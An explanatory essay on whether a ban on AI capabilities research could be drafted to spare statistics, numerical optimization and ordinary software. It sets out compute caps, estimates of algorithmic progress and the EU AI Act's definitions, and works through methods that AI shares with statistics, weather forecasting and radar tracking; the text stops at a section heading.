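# Can a ban on AI capabilities research spare statistics, optimization and ordinary software?

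## What a research ban would have to separate

AI capabilities research is research that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computation, data or money. Some proposals to halt the development of advanced AI would restrict this research by law, as well as the chips that AI companies use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a detailed draft treaty that covers both.

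Statisticians, weather forecasters and radar engineers also use much of the mathematics in modern AI systems, so a ban on capabilities research needs a boundary that a court can apply. Advocates of a ban treat that boundary as unfinished work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists defining and prohibiting research on better algorithms among the measures that a halt may need. It rates the measure's readiness as "medium", meaning that putting it into practice still takes significant effort.

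### What training a model is

An AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training means choosing the parameters so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write the task like this:

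$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i;w),\,y_i\big)$$

The symbol $w$ stands for all the parameters, and $n$ is the number of examples. Each example has an input $x_i$ and a correct output $y_i$. The model's output for that input is $h(x_i;w)$. The function $\ell$ compares the model's output with the correct one and returns the loss, a number that is larger the worse the model's output is. The goal is to find the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible.

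For a large neural network (a function built from many layers of simple operations) nobody can find the best parameters outright. Developers start from rough values and improve them in small steps:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\alpha_k\,\nabla L_k(w_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the set of parameters after $k$ steps, and $L_k$ is the average loss on a small random batch of examples. The gradient $\nabla L_k(w_k)$ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The step size $\alpha_k$ is a small positive number. This is called a *stochastic* gradient method because the batches are random. Bottou and colleagues describe it as the core strategy of large-scale machine learning.

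A toy case shows how general the recipe is. Suppose the data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the "model" has one parameter, which it returns whatever the input. The loss is the average squared difference between that parameter and the three numbers. With a starting value of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and gradually approaches 5, the mean. Judged by the formula alone, averaging three numbers this way is the same activity as training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time).

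In a language model, the input is the text so far and the correct output is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is low when the model gives the true next token a high probability. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, the exponential of the average loss per token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques in a modern AI product mostly harness the results of one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

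That first stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers then refine the model in a second stage. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. A computation of either kind is called a training run, and its size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary arithmetic steps.

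### Why advocates would restrict research as well as chips

Chips are the natural thing to control because they are bulky, expensive and made by few companies, so most plans for a halt start with a limit on the computation, measured in FLOP, used in a training run. The difficulty is that algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lowers the computation needed for a given level of AI ability.

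Suppose a law forbids training runs above $C$ FLOP, and better methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by $g$ every year. After $t$ years, a run at the legal limit produces a model that would have taken $C \times g^t$ FLOP on the day the law passed. Scher and colleagues use 3 for $g$, so after three years a run at the limit would match one that took 27 times as much computation when the law passed. The number of chips needed for a given ability would also fall, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 and would need about 1,000 two years later.

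The value of $g$ is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews one estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the required computation halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and warns that the underlying data are thin. Over three years, that interval becomes a factor of 8 to 125,000, so a regulator who sets a fixed limit does not know how far the required computation will fall in that time.

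There is also little sign that progress is slowing. OpenAI recently published the pretraining losses of 13 models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs also lower the loss, so this doesn't measure improvements in methods alone.

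Scher and colleagues have two worries beyond the steady yearly gain. The first is that some advances arrive all at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to around two years of ordinary progress arriving with little warning. The second is that a different approach to AI might need far less computation than current methods do, in which case limits on chips would hardly restrict it.

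Advocates of a ban fear that research will eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a home computer. In *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that controls would then have to become onerous and would still fail sooner. They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but they claim that making publication illegal would deter nearly everyone and cut off most of the funding.

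A limit on computation may slow algorithmic progress without any ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) splits the gains from that progress into separate innovations and attributes 88% of the extrapolated total (on a logarithmic scale) to two of them, the switch from an older design to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring larger gains in larger training runs. If most progress is of this kind, capping the size of training runs would also limit its benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which capabilities stagnate once computation stops growing, but also raises the possibility that researchers under a lasting cap would turn to methods that suit small runs.

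The best evidence on the other side comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of two leading open models and estimated the computation behind each from the original papers. About half would have been possible even if no researcher could have used more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A cap that tight would cripple AI companies. But the count treats every innovation as equal, and it is more compatible with the earlier finding than it first appears. The experiments in the original transformer paper used little computation by present standards, while the gains from transformers grow with scale. A cap would still allow that kind of discovery but withhold much of its benefit. This weakens the case for a research ban but doesn't defeat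 it, because small-scale discoveries would continue to accumulate and anyone willing to break the cap could exploit them.

The term "algorithmic progress" is also slightly misleading, because it can include gains from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Efficiency rose 12-fold from better data and 3.7-fold from better models and training methods. Their runs were tiny and their tests fairly easy, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models. But if it is roughly right, a ban that covers only algorithms would miss the larger source of progress, and much of the work it missed would be filtering and cleaning text.

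### Kinds of definition and kinds of failure

Averaging three numbers differs from training a frontier model in technique, in what the result can do, and in the amount of arithmetic. A legislator could use any of these differences to draw the line.

A **topic-based definition** forbids work in named fields or with named techniques, such as research on neural networks. A **function-based definition** forbids work based on what it does or would make possible, such as research that makes general-purpose AI models more capable. A **scale-based definition** forbids work above a stated amount of computation or hardware, such as training runs over a certain number of FLOP.

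Any rule that bans AI capabilities research can go wrong in two ways. **Overbreadth** means that the rule covers work its drafters meant to spare. The European Commission's first draft of its AI regulation, in 2021, counted "statistical approaches" among the techniques that could make software AI. Glauner (2021), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, objected that software that computes the mean of some numbers would then qualify. **Evasion** means that the targeted work continues in a form the rule does not cover. For example, if a law requires monitoring only for large clusters of chips, a developer can spread one training run over many small ones. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats this as one of the main threats to any limit on training.

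A law can cover too much or too little. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls these problems over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness, and ties the first to the European principle that a law must not go further than its purpose requires. He also insists that legal definitions be precise. A US court can strike down a criminal statute if, in the Supreme Court's words from 1926, "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Precision matters for a research ban because scientists have to know whether a project is legal before they start it.

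Schuett then tested several ways to define the scope of an AI law. Definitions by technical approach, which are close to topic-based ones, were precise but had poor coverage. Reinforcement learning is easy to recognise, but harmless game-playing programs also use it, and many risky systems don't. Definitions by capability had a similar problem, since an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects. He advised combining elements, so that a rule applies only when a certain technique is put to a certain use. He was writing about the regulation of AI products. Research is harder in one respect, because its eventual use may be unknown even to the researcher.

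Some proposals use function-based wording and would ban whatever could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that a regulator has to act before the harm, so the law must name an earlier condition that can be checked. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work.) A function-based rule can be more specific and refer, for example, to a measured improvement in a model, but then somebody has to measure it.

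### Eight test items

Eight pieces of research put these definitions to work. A good rule would spare the first five:

1. A statistician fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, by a quasi-Newton method, which estimates how the loss curves in order to choose better steps.
2. An engineer designs a Kalman filter, a procedure that corrects a running estimate of an aircraft's position and speed with each noisy radar reading.
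3. Meteorologists improve data assimilation, in which they follow a gradient to adjust the starting state of a weather model until it agrees with recent observations.
4. A programmer writes a faster routine for multiplying matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers on which most scientific computing depends.
5. A mathematician proves that a new stochastic gradient method converges, meaning that its steps settle down to a solution under stated conditions.

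It would catch the remaining three:

6. A team invents an architecture, or arrangement of a network's layers, that trains language models to the same loss with less computation.
7. A team finds a way to train a single model across many small clusters of chips that are far apart.
8. A team develops a reinforcement-learning recipe that makes a model better at solving problems in general, including kinds of problem that it did not practise on.

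This sorting follows the stated aims of the people who propose bans. Barnett's *The Closing Window* proposes restricting research that increases general-purpose AI capabilities or advances distributed training. Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of more capable general models while allowing narrow, application-specific ones, such as those for self-driving cars, and they hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". Item 6 is plainly algorithmic progress, and item 7 would let developers evade a limit on cluster size.

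Item 8 is on the list because the second stage of training has become so important. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from that stage and from extra computation while a model is in use. Item 8 also tests whether a rule measures the right thing. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, so a rule that tracked only pretraining loss would miss the recipe completely.

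Items 4 and 5 are the hardest to classify. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, so a faster routine for matrix multiplication can make training cheaper for everyone who uses it. Read literally, the definition of AI capabilities research at the start covers such a routine, because it provides the same ability for less money. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations has a category for efficiencies, which includes faster algorithms, and several of its entries are faster ways to carry out mathematically equivalent operations. An advocate of a ban could reasonably want item 4 on the other list. But the same routine may also help someone simulate a bridge or an airliner's wing, and it may be impossible to tell from the code which use the programmer intended.

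Item 5 is more loosely linked to AI. Barnett's catalogue also includes AdamW, an optimizer, which is a rule for turning gradients into steps. A convergence proof involves no training and need not mention language models. It applies to any loss function that meets its conditions, whether the parameters describe a chatbot or the spread of a disease. But an AI company can also learn from the proof that a new optimizer is worth trying, and can run that experiment without telling the mathematician.

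## Methods that frontier AI shares with statistics, numerical computing and signal processing

AI developers regularly use results that other people worked out for other purposes, which makes a faster matrix routine or a convergence proof hard to classify under a ban. For several central methods, the calculation is the same in AI as in its other uses, and AI researchers contributed what surrounds it.

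### Logistic regression and the last layer of a language model

Suppose a hospital statistician wants the probability that a patient will be readmitted within a month, given a list of measurements $x$ such as age and blood pressure. Logistic regression computes it as

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ set how much each measurement counts, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a patient who came back and 0 for one who did not, the loss is

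$$\ell=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model gave a patient a 0.8 chance of readmission and the patient was not readmitted, the loss is $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.61.

A language model ends with the same calculation, but with many possible outcomes. Its earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers $h$. Its last layer holds a list of weights $u_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and gives that token the probability

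$$p_k=\frac{e^{u_k\cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot h}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true next token. Statisticians call this multinomial logistic regression. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, the formula for the probability would reduce to $\sigma((u_1-u_0)\cdot h)$, which is the hospital's model with $h$ in place of $x$.

So the difference lies in $h$. The statistician chooses the measurements, while a neural network learns which numbers to feed into its last layer. The smallest network that does this has one extra layer:

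$$p=\sigma\big(v\cdot\varphi(Wx+c)+b\big)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of weights, $c$ and $v$ are lists of weights, and $\varphi$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as $\max(0,z)$, applied to each number separately. Without $\varphi$, the two layers of weights multiply out into one, and the model is logistic regression again.

Suppose two drugs each help a patient when taken alone but cancel out when taken together. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the patient takes the corresponding drug and 0 if not. Logistic regression on these two inputs cannot represent the pattern, because if each drug raises the predicted chance of recovery, both together must raise it further. A neural network can represent it with two hidden units, $h_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$. The combination $h_1-2h_2$ equals 1 for a patient on exactly one drug and 0 for a patient on neither or both. Logistic regression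 can also represent the pattern if a statistician thinks to add the product $x_1x_2$ as a third input.

The loss in logistic regression is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a method that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. Adding a hidden layer removes this guarantee.

A legislator might therefore define a neural network as a model with at least one hidden layer and leave logistic regression alone. That would spare the statistician in item 1 but still cover many other statisticians. R, the standard free software for statistics, comes with a package called nnet that fits networks with a single hidden layer. The package also has a function for multinomial logistic regression, which calls the same neural-network code without the hidden layer and fits the weights by a quasi-Newton method. This means someone can carry out item 1 exactly as described by running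 a neural-network program.

### Backpropagation and the weather

To train a network with hidden layers, a developer needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters of every layer. Write the network as a chain of steps, $s_{k+1}=f_k(s_k,\theta_k)$, where $s_k$ is the list of numbers that enters layer $k$ and $\theta_k$ holds that layer's parameters. The loss $L$ depends on the final output $s_K$. The calculation starts at the end and works backwards:

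$$\lambda_K=\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_K},\qquad \lambda_k=\Big(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial s_k}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{k+1},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_k}=\Big(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial\theta_k}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{k+1}$$

Each $\lambda_k$ measures how much the loss would change if $s_k$ changed slightly. One backward sweep gives the gradient for every parameter and takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one forward run. Changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the model would take a billion runs for a billion parameters.

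For example, multiplying 2 by 3 gives 6, and squaring that gives a loss of 36. Working backwards, we find that the loss changes 12 times as fast as the 6, and so $3\times12=36$ times as fast as the 2. The same calculation applies to a neural network, where the 2 is a weight and the 3 is an input, and to a weather forecast, where the 2 is the starting state and the two operations are steps forward in time.

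AI researchers call this calculation backpropagation, and numerical analysts call it reverse-mode automatic differentiation. Numerical analysts usually credit it to Seppo Linnainmaa, who described it in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. He wanted to know how rounding errors in a long computation affect its result. Control engineers had reached the same backward equations by about 1960, while looking for the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. In their version, $s_k$ is the state of the vehicle at time $k$, $\theta_k$ is the setting of its controls, and $\lambda_k$ is the adjoint variable.

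Meteorologists adopted the adjoint method in the 1980s, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put it into daily use in 1997. The state $s_k$ is now the whole atmosphere at time $k$, and the unknown is the starting state $s_0$. Observations arrive throughout the period, so each backward step has an extra term for the mismatch $J_k$ between the model and the observations at that time:

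$$\lambda_k=\Big(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial s_k}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_{k+1}+\frac{\partial J_k}{\partial s_k}$$

The last result, $\lambda_0$, is the gradient that the meteorologists in item 3 follow to adjust a starting state. AI developers adjust parameters instead, but that difference is a weak basis for a law because meteorologists also use the method to estimate uncertain constants in their models.

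Improvements in automatic differentiation can help both AI developers and other scientists, such as meteorologists. The backward sweep needs all the intermediate states, which may not fit in memory for a large language model or a long weather simulation, so programs save some of them and recompute the rest. Andreas Griewank published an efficient schedule for this in 1992, for automatic differentiation in general. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a family of large language models, describes an extension to the company's differentiation software that gives engineers finer control over what to recompute.

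### Muon and a matrix iteration from the 1970s

Optimizers differ in how they use the gradient. AdamW, for years the usual choice for language models, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix. Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *The Polar Express*, give a rule equivalent to this one, where $\eta$ is the step size:

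$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\mathrm{polar}(M_t),\qquad M_t=(1-\beta)\,G_t+\beta\,M_{t-1}$$

$W_t$ is the weight matrix after $t$ steps, $G_t$ is its gradient, and $M_t$ is a running average of recent gradients. The function $\mathrm{polar}$ sets Muon apart. Any matrix can stretch space by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. In the decomposition $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, the matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and $U$ and $V$ hold the directions. The function returns $UV^\top$, which keeps the directions and sets every singular value to 1. A few directions tend to dominate the gradient of a large layer, so one explanation for Muon's success is that it also takes full-sized steps in the weaker directions.

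Computing $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ outright is slow. When Amsel and colleagues tried it, each training step took twice as long. Muon uses the Newton-Schulz iteration instead, whose simplest version is

$$X_0=\frac{M}{\|M\|_F},\qquad X_{t+1}=\tfrac32X_t-\tfrac12X_tX_t^\top X_t$$

The number $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Let $M$ be the 2-by-2 matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that its singular values are 3 and 4. The sum of squares is 25, and dividing by 5 leaves 0.6 and 0.8. One step of the iteration gives

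$$1.5(0.6)-0.5(0.6)^3=0.792,\qquad 1.5(0.8)-0.5(0.8)^3=0.944$$

A second step gives 0.940 and 0.995, and further steps bring both numbers closer to 1. The procedure only multiplies and adds matrices, so it is well suited to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI models.

Several mathematicians published iterations of this family in 1970 and 1971. Scientists have used the polar factor in electronic structure calculations and in simulations of quarks. Numerical analysts later adopted methods that converge faster but require matrix inverses or similar operations. Those operations are awkward on a GPU, so AI researchers went back to the older approach.

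The weakness of Newton-Schulz is that it starts slowly. Each step multiplies a very small singular value by only about 1.5, so a value of 0.001 needs 18 steps to pass 0.9. Jordan used a numerical search to find a better polynomial, $3.4445x-4.7750x^3+2.0315x^5$, which multiplies small values by more than 3 per step but doesn't converge to 1. Muon works despite the remaining error of about 0.3.

Amsel and colleagues replaced the search with a theorem. They assume that the singular values lie between $\ell$ and $u$, and look for the polynomial that brings the whole interval as close to 1 as possible:

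$$\min_{p}\ \max_{x\in[\ell,u]}\,|1-p(x)|$$

After one step the interval is narrower, and the method solves the problem again for the new interval. The paper proves that choosing the best polynomial at each step also gives the best possible result for the whole sequence. With the paper's settings, the first polynomial multiplies small singular values by about 8. The underlying approximation theory goes back to Chebyshev in the 1850s.

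They then trained GPT-2 models with the new polynomials inside Muon. For a model with 774 million parameters trained on one billion tokens of text, the final loss on held-out text was 3.340, against 3.398 with Jordan's polynomial. Both versions use the same amount of arithmetic per step, so the improvement counts as algorithmic progress. The gap was much smaller after ten billion tokens, at 2.913 against 2.921. Using more than five or six iterations did not lower the loss further, and neither did using the exact polar factor.

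Muon has spread quickly. *The Polar Express* already mentioned its use in Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using Muon for most parts of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, with eight iterations of Jordan's polynomial and two of a gentler one that brings the singular values to 1. Microsoft used Muon for the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2, according to *Tune the Baseline First* (2026). *Gram Newton-Schulz* (2026), a Princeton thesis on making the iteration faster, describes Muon as "quickly becoming the optimizer of choice".

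DeepSeek's engineers borrowed another general method for the same model's architecture. The network carries several parallel streams of numbers from layer to layer and mixes them with a matrix. Over many layers, the mixing can make the numbers grow uncontrollably. To prevent this, the engineers force the matrix to have non-negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1, because such a matrix cannot amplify its input. They do this with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats both steps 20 times. Deming and Stephan published essentially the same procedure in 1940 to make tables from a census sample agree with known totals.

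### State-space models and the Kalman filter

A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. State-space models instead carry forward a summary of fixed size, much as a radar tracker does.

In the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, let $h_k$ be the running estimate of the aircraft's state. The filter first predicts the next state as $Ah_{k-1}$, using a matrix $A$ that describes the motion. When the noisy reading $x_k$ arrives, the filter compares it with the reading that the prediction implies, $CAh_{k-1}$, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference:

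$$h_k=Ah_{k-1}+K_k\,(x_k-CAh_{k-1})=(I-K_kC)A\,h_{k-1}+K_k\,x_k$$

The gain $K_k$ sets how much weight the new reading gets. For an aircraft that stays level at an unknown height, the update becomes $h_k=(1-K_k)h_{k-1}+K_kx_k$. With a gain of 0.5, a previous estimate of 1,000 metres and a reading of 1,010 metres give a new estimate of 1,005 metres.

S4, a design that Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré published in 2021, builds a layer of a neural network from

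$$h_k=\bar A\,h_{k-1}+\bar B\,x_k,\qquad y_k=C\,h_k$$

A Kalman filter whose gain has settled to a constant has exactly this form. Engineers derive the filter's matrices from physics and from measurements of the noise, while S4 learns its matrices by gradient descent. Gu and colleagues start $A$ from a special matrix that makes $h_k$ a compressed record of the whole input so far. They also unroll the recurrence into

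$$y_k=C\bar B\,x_k+C\bar A\bar B\,x_{k-1}+C\bar A^2\bar B\,x_{k-2}+\cdots$$

This is a convolution, a basic operation of signal processing, and a GPU can compute it for a whole sequence at once. Because of the structure imposed on $A$, calculating the coefficients takes little computation. A complete model stacks many such layers with nonlinear functions between them.

Gu and Tri Dao changed the recurrence itself in Mamba, which followed in 2023. In its simplest case the layer computes

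$$h_k=(1-g_k)\,h_{k-1}+g_k\,x_k,\qquad g_k=\sigma(wx_k+b)$$

The left-hand equation is the one for the level aircraft. The Kalman gain depends on how noisy the radar is, not on the reading itself. Mamba's $g_k$ does depend on the input, so a filler word can leave the layer's state almost unchanged while an important name can replace much of it. The formula for $g_k$ again has the form of logistic regression. Because the coefficients now change with the input, the layer can no longer be computed as a convolution, so Gu and Dao wrote a GPU routine based on a parallel scan, a standard technique for computing running totals on many processors.

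These additions are substantial, and a radar engineer would be unlikely to make them by accident. A ban could reasonably treat item 2 and Mamba differently, as long as it did not define the forbidden work by the recurrence. The parallel scan is harder to classify, because Simo Särkkä and Ángel García-Fernández have also used it to speed up Kalman filters.

### Text compression and combustion chemistry

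Software must divide text into tokens before a language model can process it. Many models use byte-pair encoding for this, a method Philip Gage published in a magazine for C programmers in 1994 as a way to make files smaller. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats. In "cocoa cocoon" the pair "co" occurs four times, and replacing it with Z gives "ZZa ZZon". Replacing "ZZ" with Y then gives "Ya Yon", which is half the original length, though a short table is also needed to undo the changes.

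Sennrich, Haddow and Birch put the method to a new use, machine translation, in a paper first posted in 2015. Translation systems of the time had a fixed vocabulary and failed on rare words. The researchers ran Gage's procedure, almost unchanged, on the training text and kept the merged symbols as the vocabulary. They then applied the same merges to new text, so that unfamiliar words would break into familiar pieces.

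Warp specialization is a GPU programming technique that came from outside AI. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 called warps. Programmers usually have all the warps do the same work on different data, but warp specialization gives them different jobs to do at the same time. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using separate warps to send, forward and receive data between GPUs during training. It cites a 2014 paper by Bauer, Treichler and Aiken for the technique.

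That paper presents Singe, a compiler for simulations of burning fuel. *KinetiX*, a 2024 paper on software for chemical kinetics, also describes Singe as a compiler for combustion chemistry. These simulations track many chemical species and reactions, and a single thread can't always hold the data for one point in space, so Singe splits the chemistry among warps. Bauer had already used warp specialization in 2011, in a library for moving data within a GPU. The 2014 paper is the oldest of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue and appeared more than three years before the transformer. An official reading it at the time would have had no reason to restrict it.

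### The case for a separate specialty

Advocates of a ban can reasonably reply that published numerical methods are not enough to build a frontier model. Someone has to choose the methods, combine them, tune them for language and test whether they still work in a very large model. This work has its own tools and experts, and a law could restrict it without restricting the mathematics.

The history of Muon supports them. Its inventors had tested it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and did not know whether it would work on much larger ones. *AdaMuon* (2025) describes two problems that arose when others tried it on larger models. The weights could grow too large for the 16-bit number format that developers use to save time and memory. Muon also handles only matrices, so developers still needed an Adam-type optimizer, with its own step size, for the remaining parameters and had to tune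 two sets of settings for every run.

A team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI solved both problems in 2025. They added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and rescaled Muon's updates to the usual size of AdamW's. The scaling factor comes from a short calculation. If the singular values of an $m\times n$ matrix all equal 1, its squared entries sum to the smaller of $m$ and $n$, so its root-mean-square entry is $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$. Multiplying the matrix by $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ makes the root-mean-square entry 0.2, whatever the matrix's shape. The 0.2 itself came from observing AdamW train language models. DeepSeek chose 0.18 for its V4 models, according to *MeqMuon* (2026).

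The Moonshot team then had to show that the result worked, so they trained a model called Moonlight. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonlight has 16 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. By the common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about $10^{23}$ FLOP. By the same estimate, the larger GPT-2 model that Amsel and colleagues trained on a billion tokens took about $5\times10^{18}$ FLOP, some 20,000 times less. Barnett also notes that validating an innovation at scale may take much more computation than the original research.

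Even small changes can be hard to judge without this kind of expertise. *Tune the Baseline First* examined a proposal to vary Muon's weight decay during training, which had looked better than keeping it constant. At the smallest model size, about 90% of the advantage disappeared once the researchers tuned both versions equally carefully. The rest was real, and grew from 10% of the original advantage to 21% over three model sizes. No theorem would have predicted this result, and the researchers needed 81 training runs to establish it.

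If a general method becomes an AI advance when someone adapts it, a law could apply at that point. Of the eight test items, only the three that a ban should catch involve training or refining general-purpose models. Under that rule, Amsel and colleagues could publish their theorem but would need permission for their GPT-2 experiments. An inspector could check for those experiments without understanding the theorem.

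### Results that needed little adaptation

With its GPT-2 experiments removed, *The Polar Express* would be a legal paper in numerical analysis, and an AI company could copy its table of polynomial coefficients and run the experiments in private. Amsel and colleagues describe their method as a drop-in replacement for the existing polynomials. The program that people training models need is a few lines long, with a table of eight rows of three numbers. *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026), a paper about a different optimizer, reuses the coefficients for six iterations.

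Others with no interest in neural networks had already come close to the same method. Chen and Chow derived an equivalent method for degree-3 polynomials in an unpublished 2014 manuscript. In 2022, cryptographers developed a similar technique for comparing encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Amsel and colleagues credit both, and their own contributions included proving that the approach was optimal and noticing that Muon needed it. A ban on adapting methods to AI would have restricted only the application to Muon.

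The loss of control in this case would have been modest, because the improvement was small and Muon already existed. Muon itself is a better example for advocates of a ban, since someone had to think of putting the polar factor into an optimizer and then make it work at scale. Warp specialization falls between the two, because DeepSeek's engineers adopted the idea unchanged but had to write new low-level code for it. *Tawa Automatic Warp Specialization for Modern GPUs with Asynchronous References* (2026) calls this kind of programming labour-intensive and error-prone and presents a compiler that automates it, so the expertise an inspector might look for is becoming less necessary.

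The lessons from Moonlight have also become part of general-purpose software. Muon now comes with PyTorch, a free software library that physicists and biologists use as well as AI companies. Moonshot's specialist team used a 5.7-trillion-token training run to establish its scaling factor for Muon. PyTorch users can now apply that factor by selecting the option "match_rms_adamw", and can keep the step size and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

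## Lists of techniques in the EU AI Act and US export policy

The simplest way to restrict a method is to name it, but if a hospital statistician and an AI company use the same method, the restriction covers both. EU officials have listed AI techniques to regulate products, and US officials have done so to control exports. Both lists are attempts at a topic-based definition, though neither was part of a research ban.

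### The European list of 2021

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a law on AI products. Article 3(1) of the proposal defined an AI system as software developed with at least one technique listed in an annex, and that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries. One covered all machine learning, and another covered methods based on logic and encoded knowledge, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. The last entry was "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods."

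That line caused most of the problems. Glauner's complaint about software that computes a mean follows from it, since averaging is a statistical approach and a mean can serve as a prediction. The terms "search" and "optimization" cover even more software. A car's navigation system searches for a short route, and an airline's timetable software optimizes the use of its aircraft. The requirement about outputs excluded very little, because most software that calculates anything useful produces a prediction, a recommendation or a decision.

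Minimize Regret's *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a blog post from the following month, welcomed the list's breadth, saying it "includes everything, and that's great!" A wide definition is arguably reasonable in this kind of law. The Act's heaviest duties apply to particular uses, such as screening job applicants, and a rejected applicant may not care whether the program used a neural network or old-fashioned statistics. In a research ban, though, the definition would decide what is illegal, so the same breadth would do far more damage.

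In December 2022 the member states' governments agreed on a version that deleted the annex listing techniques but kept machine learning and logic-based approaches in the definition itself. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 named no techniques. The final Act, adopted in 2024, also has no such list, and its definition closely follows one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had revised in November 2023.

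Under the current Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

The Act's definition of an AI system depends mostly on the word "infers". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make inference possible. It also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The recital therefore keeps two of the three entries from the 2021 list but drops the one on statistics and optimization.

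The Act regulates AI systems and models, and mostly does not regulate research. It exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and sets extra duties for those trained with very large amounts of computation.

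### The Commission's guidelines, exclusion by exclusion

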